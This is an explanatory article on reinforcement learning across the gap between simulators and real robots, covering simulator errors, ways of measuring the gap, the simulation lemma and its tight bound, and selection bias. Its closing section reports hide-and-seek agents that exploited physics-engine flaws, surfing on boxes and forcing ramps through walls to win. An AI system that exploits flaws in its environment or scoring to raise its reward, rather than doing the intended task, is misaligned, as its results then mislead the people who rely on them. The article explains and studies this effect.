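# Reinforcement learning in environments that are hard to simulate, and the gap between simulated and real dynamics

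## Learning from samples and what makes an environment hard to simulate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Everything outside the agent is its environment, such as a board game, the heating of a building, or the motors and legs of the robot that the agent controls. Learning this way takes many trials, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment, before connecting it to the real system. The imitation can be exact only for games and other worlds that people have made up.

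In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) used a simulator to train a controller that makes the Go2, a dog-sized robot, walk on its hind legs. In the simulator, the robot drifted negligibly whatever direction they commanded. They then ran the same controller on the real robot and commanded it to walk sideways at half a metre per second for four seconds, which should have carried it two metres to one side. It finished about 1.2 metres too far forward. A humanoid robot called Digit, which had its own controller, fell whenever they commanded it to walk backward.

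### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, fifty a second for the Go2. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a robot means the position and speed of all its parts and the condition of the ground under it. The agent picks an action, which for the Go2 is a target angle for each of its twelve joints, and a simpler controller turns these angles into motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number. Dao and Fern's reward rose as the robot's speed approached the commanded speed. For hind-leg walking, they added terms that favoured an upright posture and penalised touching the ground with the front legs.

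The rule that picks the action is the policy. Here it is a small neural network that takes in sensor readings and the command and puts out the twelve angles. Training means changing the network's weights so that the policy earns more reward over time, and "over time" has an exact definition, the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Dao and Fern set it to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away then counts for about 37 percent of its value, and one ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. Because most environments involve chance, the same policy will earn different returns on different runs, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return, the average over all possible runs.

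The states, actions, rewards, discount factor and dynamics together make up a Markov decision process. The dynamics are the rules by which the state changes, written as a transition probability p(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Real sensors seldom provide that much information. The Go2 can measure its joint angles and how fast its body is turning, but not its position in the room or its speed across the floor. The policy then has to work from observations, often with some memory of recent ones, and the problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

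### One outcome at a time

An agent with the full table of transition probabilities could in principle compute an optimal policy without trying any actions. In a sample-based method, the agent doesn't use this table, and all it learns about the probabilities from each action is the one next state that follows.

Suppose a robot slips one time in ten when it takes a certain step on a wet tile. Its data record only whether it slipped each time, so it has to estimate the probability. After 100 such steps, the estimate will typically still be off by about three percentage points. Reducing the typical error to half a point takes about 3,600 steps for this one action in one state. A walking robot passes through more states than anyone could list, and no two strides are quite the same, so the network has to generalise from states it has met to similar ones.

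Dao and Fern's training run, for example, used 1.966 billion samples. They trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of experience and then shifts the policy toward the actions that did better than expected. Each of the 20,000 batches held 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots.

Samples can come from the environment itself or from a model of it. A distribution model gives the probability of every possible next state, while a sample model gives just one next state, drawn according to those probabilities. A sample model provides less information but is far easier to write. For example, a program can simulate a morning at a supermarket from the rate at which shoppers arrive and the time each spends at the till. Each run produces one possible morning, but calculating the probability of every possible arrangement of queues at noon would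 require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of different mornings. According to course slides from McGill University (2026), sample models are often much easier to obtain, and they also allow resets and a free choice of starting state. The physics simulators used in robotics are sample models, and from here on "simulator" means a sample model.

The real system also yields one outcome at a time, like a sample model, but it is much less convenient to use. Nobody can return a real robot to the exact mid-stride position from which it started to topple and try a different action. It can't run faster than real time, a second copy costs as much as the first, and somebody has to pick it up when it falls. Dao and Fern could not even calculate the reward on the real Go2, because the calculation needs the speed of the body and the contact of each foot with the ground, which the robot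 cannot measure. They judged the result by measuring by hand where the robot stopped, to within about five centimetres.

### What makes an environment hard to simulate

The rules of Go fully determine the next position once a player has moved, so a program that applies them is an exact simulator and requires no measurements. An agent can also supply its own opponent by playing against itself. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) argues that a perfect simulator, meaning one whose data are in practice indistinguishable from real data, lies behind each of the field's successes, from chess and Atari games to the control of plasma in fusion reactors, and that most practical problems have none. The first claim goes too far, even with this loose definition of "perfect". *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), reports that quadrotor drones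 have beaten human champions at racing with policies for which simulation was a key part of training, and no simulator of a drone is perfect. Jeen's second claim holds up better, although he assumes, without trying to prove it, that an exact simulator would cost too much to build for most real problems.

Several quite different things can stand in the way, and one environment may suffer from all of them.

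Some systems are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs no longer resemble each other. Weather is a familiar example, and Aljalbout and colleagues give atmospheric turbulence as one that matters to robots. Legged robots have a milder form of the problem. Dao and Fern found that small errors in the simulator's parameters or in the starting position soon made simulated and real runs diverge, so they learned little from comparing the runs moment by moment.

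Even when a simulator's equations are good enough, the values in them are often inaccurate, because properties such as friction, mass and air resistance can be hard to measure on a particular machine. These values also change as parts wear, motors warm up and the battery loses voltage, so a simulator that matched the robot in the morning may be slightly wrong by the afternoon.

Contact is hard to simulate even when the physical parameters are known. Two surfaces that touch can stick, slide or separate, and which of these happens may depend on deformations too small to see. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and contacts as points, because that is fast to compute. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) encountered the limits of this simplification with TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 centimetres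 tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. They trained several policies with the usual precaution of varying the simulator's friction, masses and other settings between practice runs. These policies all walked on the laboratory floor, which was uneven and slippery, but they all fell on a gym mat six centimetres thick. Training on a hard floor with varied friction had not prepared them for a soft one. Cloth is even harder to simulate, because it has no fixed shape and touches itself wherever it folds.

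People are also hard to simulate, because nobody has equations for their behavior. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators usually represent a person as a simple agent with preset movements and a few basic reactions. A shop that wants to learn a pricing policy has a similar problem. Its sales records show how customers responded to the prices it charged, but very little about how they would respond to prices it never tried. Jeen describes this as a general feature of real data. The records come from whatever controller was already in use, which was meant to perform well, not to try a wide range of actions. A simulator learned from such records can be badly wrong in exactly the situations a new policy would lead to. Customers may also change their habits once the pricing changes, which makes even a good model of last year's customers out of date.

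The last obstacle is computing time. A simulator advances in small time steps, and shorter steps generally make it more accurate, but halving the step doubles the work. The extra time may not matter much for a single forecast, but it does for training, where a simulator ten times slower turns a one-day run into ten days. Simulators for reinforcement learning are therefore often less accurate than the best physical models available.

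An environment can be hard to predict but easy to simulate. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but one line of code can simulate it perfectly by producing each face one time in six. Conversely, anyone can predict that a towel thrown at a chair will end up draped over it or on the floor, but simulating how it folds on the way is computationally difficult. For training, the simulator needs to produce the right outcomes with the right frequencies. A weather model that can't predict the date of next month's storm might still be useful for training an agent to cope with storms, provided that its storms are about as frequent and violent as real ones. Chaos alone therefore doesn't rule out a useful simulator, though it makes one harder to check. Wrong frequencies are a more serious problem, and missing outcomes are worse still, like the soft floor that was absent from the training of TOCABI's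 policies.

Researchers disagree about whether better models will eventually remove these obstacles. Jeen contrasts the "big world hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton, that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, that deep networks will keep converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. Little in current robotics depends on who is right, because today's simulators are plainly imperfect.

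### Why researchers train in simulators all the same

The main reason to train in simulation is that a single real robot would take too long to collect the samples. At fifty actions a second, it would have to walk for about 455 days without a pause to collect Dao and Fern's 1.966 billion samples. Spread over 4,096 simulated robots, the same experience amounts to two hours and forty minutes of simulated time for each, and simulators can also run faster than real time. Cha and colleagues used about 983 million samples at 125 actions a second, which would take about 91 days on the real TOCABI but amounts to 32 minutes for each of their 4,096 simulated copies.

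*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives a lower estimate of tens of millions of interactions, which it equates with months of continuous operation. These figures are hard to reconcile, because ten million interactions take a little over two days at fifty actions a second. The months would have to come from repairs, resets and supervision, which real training does require. A policy acts almost at random at the start of training, so a 100-kilogram humanoid falls repeatedly, causing wear on the machine and some danger to people nearby. Falls in a simulator cause neither. A simulator can also produce on demand the rare events that a robot most needs to survive, such as a hard shove, and it can repeat an experiment exactly, which helps when comparing methods.

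### The dynamics gap and the performance gap

The whole difference between simulator and reality, including its effects on a policy, is usually called the sim-to-real gap. One part of it, the dynamics gap, is the difference in which next states the two environments produce, and how often, when the same action is taken in the same state. Differences in sensing, such as simulated camera images that look unlike real ones, are not part of the dynamics gap. Another part, the performance gap, is the difference between a particular policy's expected return in the simulator and its expected return on the real system. Dao and Fern never measured the performance gap for the Go2 because they could not compute the reward on the real robot, so the 1.2 metres of drift serve as a proxy.

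A large dynamics gap need not produce a large performance gap. If the simulator is wrong only about situations the policy never enters, the error does not affect performance, and a policy that corrects itself can tolerate a good deal of error elsewhere. Aljalbout and colleagues accordingly hold that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, and they state the aim of the field as making the performance gap small. Taken literally, that aim is incomplete, because engineers want a high return on the real system and a small gap does not guarantee one. A policy that makes the robot fall over immediately in both simulation and reality has a performance gap close to zero. A small gap is useful because it makes the return in the simulator a fair guide to the real one.

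## Where simulated dynamics differ from real ones and how the difference is measured

A command to bend a robot's knee passes through a communication link, a low-level controller, power electronics, a motor and gears before the leg moves and the foot pushes on the floor. Simulators usually leave out some of these stages and simplify the others. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues lists the resulting errors with the typical symptom of each, and classes errors in the motors and electronics separately from errors in the dynamics. But in the notation p(s′ | s, a), the action a is the policy's output, so a motor that responds late changes the next state and also adds to the dynamics gap.

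### Between the policy and the motor

In simulation, commands normally arrive immediately. On a real robot, messages can arrive late or get lost, and engineers often program the robot to slow to a safe stop if the connection stays broken. They almost never simulate this behaviour, so the real robot may freeze or slow down jerkily in ways that never occurred in training. Virtual walls, which stop a robot from entering certain areas, cause a similar mismatch if only the real robot has them.

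The command then reaches the low-level controller, such as the one that turns the Go2's target angles into torques. On many robots, the last layers of control run on the manufacturer's hardware and firmware, which outsiders usually can't inspect. These layers may smooth the command, limit how fast it changes, or cap it to protect the motor. The details vary by manufacturer, so general-purpose simulators leave them out. As a result, the same command may move the real joint differently from the simulated one, or even make the real joint unstable.

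Most simulators also treat a motor as if it immediately produced torque in exact proportion to the command. A real motor takes time to respond, and its electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds. It may also have a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no movement. If a robot starts to lean and the policy's small correction falls in the dead zone, the robot keeps leaning until the policy issues a much larger correction, which may push it too far the other way. Loose gears have a similar effect because the motor has to take up the slack whenever it changes direction. These problems can cause jerky, delayed or unstable movements, especially at high speed, and jitter when a joint should be moving very slowly.

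In battery-powered robots, the torque available to the motor also depends on the battery. Its voltage drops when the robot draws a lot of current, and the size of the drop varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely include batteries, so a policy that relies on nearly full torque for a jump may always get that torque in simulation but not on the real robot.

### Between the motor and the ground

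Simulators that treat a robot's parts as rigid ignore that real frames bend and vibrate under load and that real joints are slightly springy. A real robot's foot may therefore land a little away from where its joint angles would put it.

Contact with the ground introduces further errors. Under the usual law of friction, two surfaces don't slide as long as the sideways force is less than the force pressing them together multiplied by a friction coefficient. The permitted forces, drawn as arrows from the point of contact, fill a cone. Many simulators replace the cone with a pyramid because its flat sides make the calculation easier. If the pyramid has four sides and fits inside the cone, a foot has full grip in four directions but about 29 percent less in the directions halfway between them. The cone is also a simplification, because real friction changes with sliding speed. Other simulators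 put an imaginary spring between touching bodies, which lets them sink into each other slightly before it pushes them apart. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, such shortcuts can create forces that don't exist in reality, and a robot that learned to grasp in a simulator that uses them may let objects slip.

Even a good contact model needs the right parameter values. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on snow and on dry ground. Its sensors may report the same state on both, but the same action has different results because the friction differs. A policy trained with the wrong friction, mass or air resistance tends to overshoot or undershoot.

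Simulators also introduce errors by advancing time in steps. Euler's method, the simplest, assumes that speed stays constant during each step. A dropped ball falls 4.905 metres in one second, but Euler's method with steps of a fiftieth of a second gives 4.807 metres, almost ten centimetres too little. Halving the step halves the error. Robot simulators generally use shorter steps or better methods, but small errors can still build up over a long task.

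As a real robot wears, its gears loosen and its parts become less stiff, so its performance may drift or it may start to vibrate.

Simulated people introduce a different sort of error, because a policy can learn to exploit the simple rules they follow. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, for example, a delivery robot may learn not to slow down for them.

Simulated sensors also have fewer flaws than real ones. A simulated camera may lack lens distortion, for example. Many simulators add the same level of random noise to every reading, whereas a real depth sensor becomes less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects.

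Aljalbout and colleagues don't estimate how large each of these errors is, and no single ranking would suit every robot. Contact errors probably matter more for a robot hand assembling parts than for a drone, which rarely touches solid objects.

### Putting numbers on the two gaps

The survey defines the dynamics gap as an average:

G_dyn = E[ D( p_sim(· | s, a) ‖ p_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here p_sim(· | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state in the simulator, and p_real(· | s, a) gives the same for the real system. D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive when they differ. E is the average over the states and actions that occur on the real system. A common choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. If a real robot slips on a wet tile 10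 percent of the time and a simulated one 5 percent, the total variation distance for that step is 0.05.

Even with a fixed D, the dynamics gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator, because the policy affects which states and actions occur. A simulator can be accurate when a robot walks slowly and inaccurate when the same robot runs.

The performance gap of a policy π is simpler:

G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

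J is the expected return. Because the formula takes an absolute value, it gives the same result whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates the policy's return. The direction of the error matters in practice because overestimation may lead an engineer to put a bad policy on a real robot.

The gap in dynamics and the gap in performance don't determine each other. Suppose a simulator is deterministic and gets every joint angle wrong by a thousandth of a degree. The simulated and real next states are never exactly the same, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, at every step, but the robot would still walk just as well. Now suppose a second simulator is exact except that it lacks a raised sill in a doorway. A real robot takes 1,000 time steps to cross the room, trips on the sill at the last one and never earns the reward for getting through. The distance averaged over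 all the steps is only 0.001, but the policy fails every time.

The first example depends on the choice of D, since a D based on the distance between next states would give a tiny value. The second applies whatever D is, because an average over many steps can obscure one disastrous step. Aljalbout and colleagues also cite experiments in which a learned model that was accurate mainly near high-return states led to better control than one trained to be equally accurate everywhere. In another study they cite, choosing a simulator's physical parameters based on the resulting control performance worked better than using the most likely values.

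### Replaying recorded actions

The formula for the dynamics gap requires the real transition probabilities, which nobody has. A cheap substitute is to record the actions and states of a real run, start the simulator in the same initial state, and feed it the same actions. The offline replay error is the average squared distance between the simulated and recorded states:

E_replay = (1/T) Σ ‖ s_sim,t − s_real,t ‖²

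where the sum runs over the T time steps of the recording. Engineers can calculate this from old logs without running the robot again, which makes it useful early in a project or when a new trial would be dangerous.

The policy can't correct errors during the replay, so an early error can grow even if the robot would easily have recovered from it. Dao and Fern ran into this problem. One remedy is to reset the simulator to the recorded state at every step and measure only the error in the next state, which is closer to the definition of the dynamics gap. Either way, the test covers only situations in the recording, so a replay of a robot walking on a flat floor gives no information about stairs.

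### Comparing scores

Researchers can in principle measure the performance gap directly by running the same policy in simulation and on the real system and comparing the returns. But they often can't compute the reward on the real system, as with the Go2, so they usually compare success rates or other scores instead.

These scores are uncertain unless they come from many trials. NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for robot simulation, gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90 percent of 70 trials. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5 to 95.9 percent. Narrowing the interval to between 88.0 and 91.8 percent takes 1,030 trials, which is easy in a simulator but very slow on a real robot.

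*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) compares scores in a case where the simulator's rules are exact. The team works on the Autonomous Internet of Things (AIoT), in which agents use networks of sensors and switches or motors to control things like buildings and power grids. Few researchers can experiment on a power grid, so the team built a stand-in on which an agent plays the Atari game Breakout. It cost less than $400, not counting the computers.

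Three agents each trained for 10 million steps using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each possible action. The first agent played in an ordinary simulator, which supplies the screen image and then waits for an action. The second saw the game through a camera pointed at a monitor, but the game still waited for it to act. The third played on the full real system, where the game ran on a separate computer at 60 frames a second whether or not the agent had acted. It pressed keys through a device that imitates a keyboard and holds each key down for about 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

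In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is the level of an average human. Each score is the average of the middle half of 100 test games.

| Test setting | Training time in this setting | Score of agent trained in this setting | Score of agent trained in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Real camera input | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Full real system | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

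The camera alone reduced the simulator-trained agent to roughly random play. Zhou and colleagues describe its loss on the real system as 1,160 percent, or 11.6 times the difference between random and human play. Since the rules of Breakout are the same in all three settings, and the game still waited for the agent in the camera test, the drop in that test came from sensing, not dynamics. Because the camera had already made the agent's play roughly random, its score on the full system can't show how much the keyboard and the continuously running game would have lowered its score without the camera.

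Among the agents trained on real input, the one on the full system scored about a quarter less than the one that only had to deal with the camera, which gives some indication of that loss. But the full system both adds the keyboard and removes the waiting, and with only one training run per setting, some of the difference could be luck.

The agents were also sensitive to the position of the image. Shifting the cropped camera image by just five pixels reduced the performance of both agents trained on real input to about 0.02. Part of the simulator-trained agent's failure may therefore have come from slight misalignment, as well as from the blur and altered colours that the researchers observed. They used a standard algorithm without any special preparation for changes in the image, so the result shows how bad the gap can be when nothing is done to reduce it.

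### Checking whether the simulator ranks policies correctly

Engineers often have several policies and want to know which will work best on the real robot. For this purpose a simulator's scores can be wrong as long as their order is right. Suppose two simulators give the following success rates for three policies:

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 55% | 80% |
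| Policy B | 60% | 35% | 54% |
| Policy C | 50% | 30% | 56% |
| Mean bias error | | −23.3 points | 0 |
| Correlation with real rates | | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 6.7 points |

Simulator 1 underestimates every policy's success rate by 20 to 25 points but ranks the policies correctly. Simulator 2 is off by at most 6 points, yet an engineer who used it to choose between B and C would pick the worse one. Simulator 2 does correctly predict whether policy B succeeds at least half the time, while Simulator 1 does not.

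The last three rows are standard measures. The mean bias error is the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, as they do for Simulator 2. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses it to test a simulator for surgical robots. The correlation is Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if all the simulated rates are far too low.

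The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, it finds the largest real difference in score between each policy and any other that the simulator misorders relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, whose real rates differ by 10 points, so the result is (0 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7. Researchers often report this measure alongside correlation because correlation can be high despite such a swap, as it is here at 0.92.

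Recent tests with real robots mostly resemble Simulator 1. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed a robot arm's workspace from a short video and tested three policies on two tasks, both in the reconstruction and on the real arm. The reconstruction ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than the real arm's, except in one case where they matched. Each policy had only fifteen trials per task, so these differences amount to one or two trials each. A random ordering of three policies would also be correct one time in six.

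*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a harder test, with eight versions of a policy. The simulator was a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will see. It ranked the versions accurately, but again its success rates were lower than the real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) has more real-world data. Its simulated results for picking up objects had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those from 752 real trials. The evidence for opening and closing things was less certain because there were fewer real trials.

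A simulator may predict real performance well on one measure and badly on another. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. They used two kinds of household task, each with and without a change to the scene, and ran 30 trials per policy in each of the four settings, both in simulation and on a real arm. In all four settings, the simulator correctly ranked the policies by how often they completed the task without a safety violation, such as knocking something over. Across the twelve combinations of policy and setting, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.88 for this measure and 0.91 for completing the task at all. The correlation for safety violations was only 0.09, so the simulated violation rate was practically useless as a guide to the real one. Some of the mismatch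 may come from the scoring, since a program detected violations in the simulator while a human operator judged them on the real arm. The real scenes were also approximate copies of the simulated ones.

A policy can also have similar success rates in simulation and reality but behave differently. In one task from *X2Real* (2026), a robot had to put a bowl in the middle of a table and a spoon in the bowl. The policy succeeded every time in reality and 80 percent of the time in simulation, but the real robot placed the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one could need several attempts. The policy's simulated success rates were low on three tasks that required precision, where a failed attempt is harder to recover from. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general tasks, and the correlation for the total score was 0.84.

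The policies in *X2Real* and in *DREAM*'s ranking test had learned from real data, and they may have done worse in the simulator because they had not been trained there. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator may instead have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Its simulated score will then be too high, by an amount that differs between policies. A simulator that correctly ranks policies trained on real data may therefore still misrank policies trained inside it.

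## How a small error in the simulator becomes a large loss in reality

Suppose a simulated robot puts its foot down a millimetre from where the real one would. Its next step then starts from a slightly wrong position and adds another error. Over many steps, these small errors can add up to a large difference between simulated and real return. Training makes this worse because it searches for the policy with the highest simulated return, and some policies achieve a high return only because of errors in the simulator.

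### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much the errors can add up to. It concerns the value of a state, V(s), which is the expected return of a policy that starts in state s. The Bellman equation splits this value into the reward for the current step and the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ follows s under the policy, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation holds both in the simulator and on the real system, each with its own rewards and probabilities. Subtracting the simulator's version from the real one and rearranging gives:

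V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = [r_real(s) − r_sim(s)] + γ Σ [p_real(s′ | s) − p_sim(s′ | s)] V_real(s′) + γ Σ p_sim(s′ | s) [V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)]

Suppose the rewards differ by at most e_R in any state. Suppose also that the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities sum to at most e_T, which is twice the total variation distance. The simulator then puts at most e_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the misplaced probability changes the value by at most γe_T / (2(1 − γ)). The last sum is a weighted average of the value differences at the next states. If Δ is the largest such difference at any state, this sum contributes at most γΔ. Therefore:

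Δ ≤ e_R + γe_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γΔ

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the simulation lemma:

Δ ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γe_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Suppose γ = 0.99, the rewards are exact (e_R = 0) and e_T = 0.01, so the simulator misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step. The lemma's bound then allows an error of up to 49.5 in a policy's estimated value, about half the highest possible return of 100.

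Errors in the reward matter much less. If every reward is wrong by 0.01, the bound rises by only 1. A wrong reward affects one step, whereas a wrong next state can affect every reward that follows. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference in terms of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that count. The bound on the loss grows in proportion to this horizon for reward errors and with its square for transition errors.

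### Counting misplaced probability only once

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the figure of 49.5 is too high even for the worst case. The lemma in effect adds another half percent of misplaced probability at every step, so the total reaches 100 percent after 200 steps and an impossible 150 percent after 300. A simulated run can diverge from the real one only once, but the lemma keeps counting runs that have already diverged.

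Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the simulator and the real system still agree. At least 99.5 percent of the overlap survives each step, so at least 0.995ᵗ of it remains after t steps. This is 61 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 200. They then assume the worst about everything outside the overlap, namely that it earns a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The result is:

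Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_T/2))

With the same numbers as before, this comes to 100 − 66.9, or about 33.1.

This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it. A simulated robot walks forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The real robot is identical, except that at each step it has a 0.5% chance of falling, after which it never gets up and earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 66.9 instead of 100. At fifty steps a second, the real robot falls after four seconds on average, so this small per-step error would be obvious to anyone watching.

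The discount factor makes a large difference. The table keeps e_R = 0 and e_T = 0.01:

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

The two bounds nearly agree for short horizons. For long horizons, the original lemma allows an error several times larger than the highest possible return, and even the tight bound allows an error equal to most of the return.

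Both bounds also require e_T to cover the worst error over all states and actions, which Luo and colleagues note is hard to measure in practice. They give another version that uses the average error on recorded data, but it adds a term that grows as the new policy moves away from the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, this term alone exceeds the highest possible return unless the two policies are almost identical. Accuracy on recorded data therefore guarantees very little about a policy that behaves differently.

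### Smooth dynamics

These bounds are of little use for a deterministic simulator of continuous motion. As in the earlier joint-angle example, the total variation distance can be 1 at every step even when the errors are negligible, and Lobel and Parr's formula then gives an error bound of 99 out of 100. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) use the distance between states instead. Their result applies to deterministic dynamics that are smooth, meaning that a small change in the state or action can cause only a limited change in the next state.

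Let d be the largest distance between the simulated and real next states after the same action in the same state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two runs, including the effect of the policy choosing slightly different actions in slightly different states. If the runs are a distance g apart, they are at most Lg + d apart one step later. Starting from the same state, their distance after t steps is therefore at most:

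d(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

Suppose a simulated run and a real run start in the same state. At each step, the gap between them is multiplied by at most L, and the simulator's error adds at most a thousandth of a millimetre. If L is 0.9, the runs never get more than a hundredth of a millimetre apart. If L is 1, they can be a tenth of a millimetre apart after 100 steps. If L is 1.1, they can be 14 centimetres apart after 100 steps, which take two seconds on a robot that acts fifty times a second.

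If the reward changes by at most K for each unit of distance between the runs, the two returns differ by at most:

e_R / (1 − γ) + γKd / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

This formula requires γL to be less than 1, so that discounting shrinks the later rewards faster than the runs separate. With γ = 0.99, L has to be below about 1.01. If L is larger, the series in the proof has no finite sum, so the formula gives no bound on the difference in return. Timor and colleagues leave this case open. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 100, and it may still be small, but this argument can't show that. The case matters in robotics because nearby runs separate in chaotic systems, and because a foot that barely clears a step ends up somewhere quite different from one that catches on it.

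Timor and colleagues checked the formula on 525 artificial problems, and it held in every one. The bound was usually far too high, with a median of about 29 times the actual difference in one family of problems and 286 times in the other, although in a few problems the actual difference came within 0.1 percent of the bound. The bound is high partly because the formula assumes that any reaction of the policy could drive the runs apart, whereas a good policy often brings them back together.

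### Why many policies transfer much better than the bounds suggest

All of these bounds describe the worst case, in which every error does as much harm as possible. When errors do less harm, the loss can be much smaller. If the real robot recovers from each fall within ten steps on average, instead of never getting up, its return rises from 66.9 to 95.7 and the performance gap shrinks from 33.1 to 4.3, even though the simulator's one-step error is the same.

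In practice, errors also partly cancel, and many occur in situations where they hardly affect the reward. Simulation helped train the drones that beat human champions, and Dao and Fern's Go2 walked on its hind legs in reality even though it drifted. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that for policies trained across many simulator variants, the loss grows more slowly than the length of the task, under certain assumptions about the variants.

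### Choosing the policy that scores best

The simulation lemma compares the returns of a single policy in two environments. But training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator from among many, which favours policies that earn higher returns there than they would in reality.

Suppose an engineer has several policies, each with a real return of 70. The simulator's score for each policy is independently either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability, so each policy scores 80 or 60. The scores are right on average, but if the engineer picks the higher-scoring of two policies, its score will be 80 three times out of four and 75 on average. With ten policies, the highest score is almost always 80.

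Here the engineer's forecast is wrong, but the choice of policy does no harm because the policies are equally good. The outcome is worse when the simulator is less accurate about some policies than others. Suppose one sturdy policy has a real return of 70, and the simulator scores it correctly. A hundred fragile policies each have a real return of 40, and their simulated scores are independent and normally distributed around 40 with a standard deviation of 15. Nine times out of ten, at least one fragile policy scores above 70, so the engineer picks a fragile policy and gets a return of 40 instead of 70.

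*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect the simulation optimization bias. It proves that when policies are scored on a random sample of simulator variants, the highest score is, on average, at least as high as the best policy's true average return over all variants. According to a review, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), the bias tends to shrink as the number of variants grows. However, adding variants does not remove an error that they all share, such as the hard floor used in training TOCABI's policies.

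The tight bound also limits how much return can be lost by choosing the wrong policy. With γ = 0.99 and e_T = 0.01, the simulator might underestimate the best policy's return by 33.1 and overestimate the chosen policy's by the same amount, so the chosen policy could be worse than the best one by as much as 66.2 out of 100.

Reinforcement learning tries far more policies than an engineer choosing among a hundred finished ones. It changes the policy thousands of times, each time toward actions that did better than expected in the simulator, whether or not they would do better in reality. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly.

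### Policies that exploited their simulators

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by machine-learning systems. One concerns a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues built with MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at the right angle, which forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

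Tricks like these depend on how a particular engine computes contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) explains that MuJoCo uses soft constraints, while the PhysX engine uses hard ones and then corrects any overlap, so the same scene can produce different forces and motion. A policy that works in one engine but fails in another may be exploiting how the first computes contact, and engineers can test for this without a robot by running the policy in a second engine.

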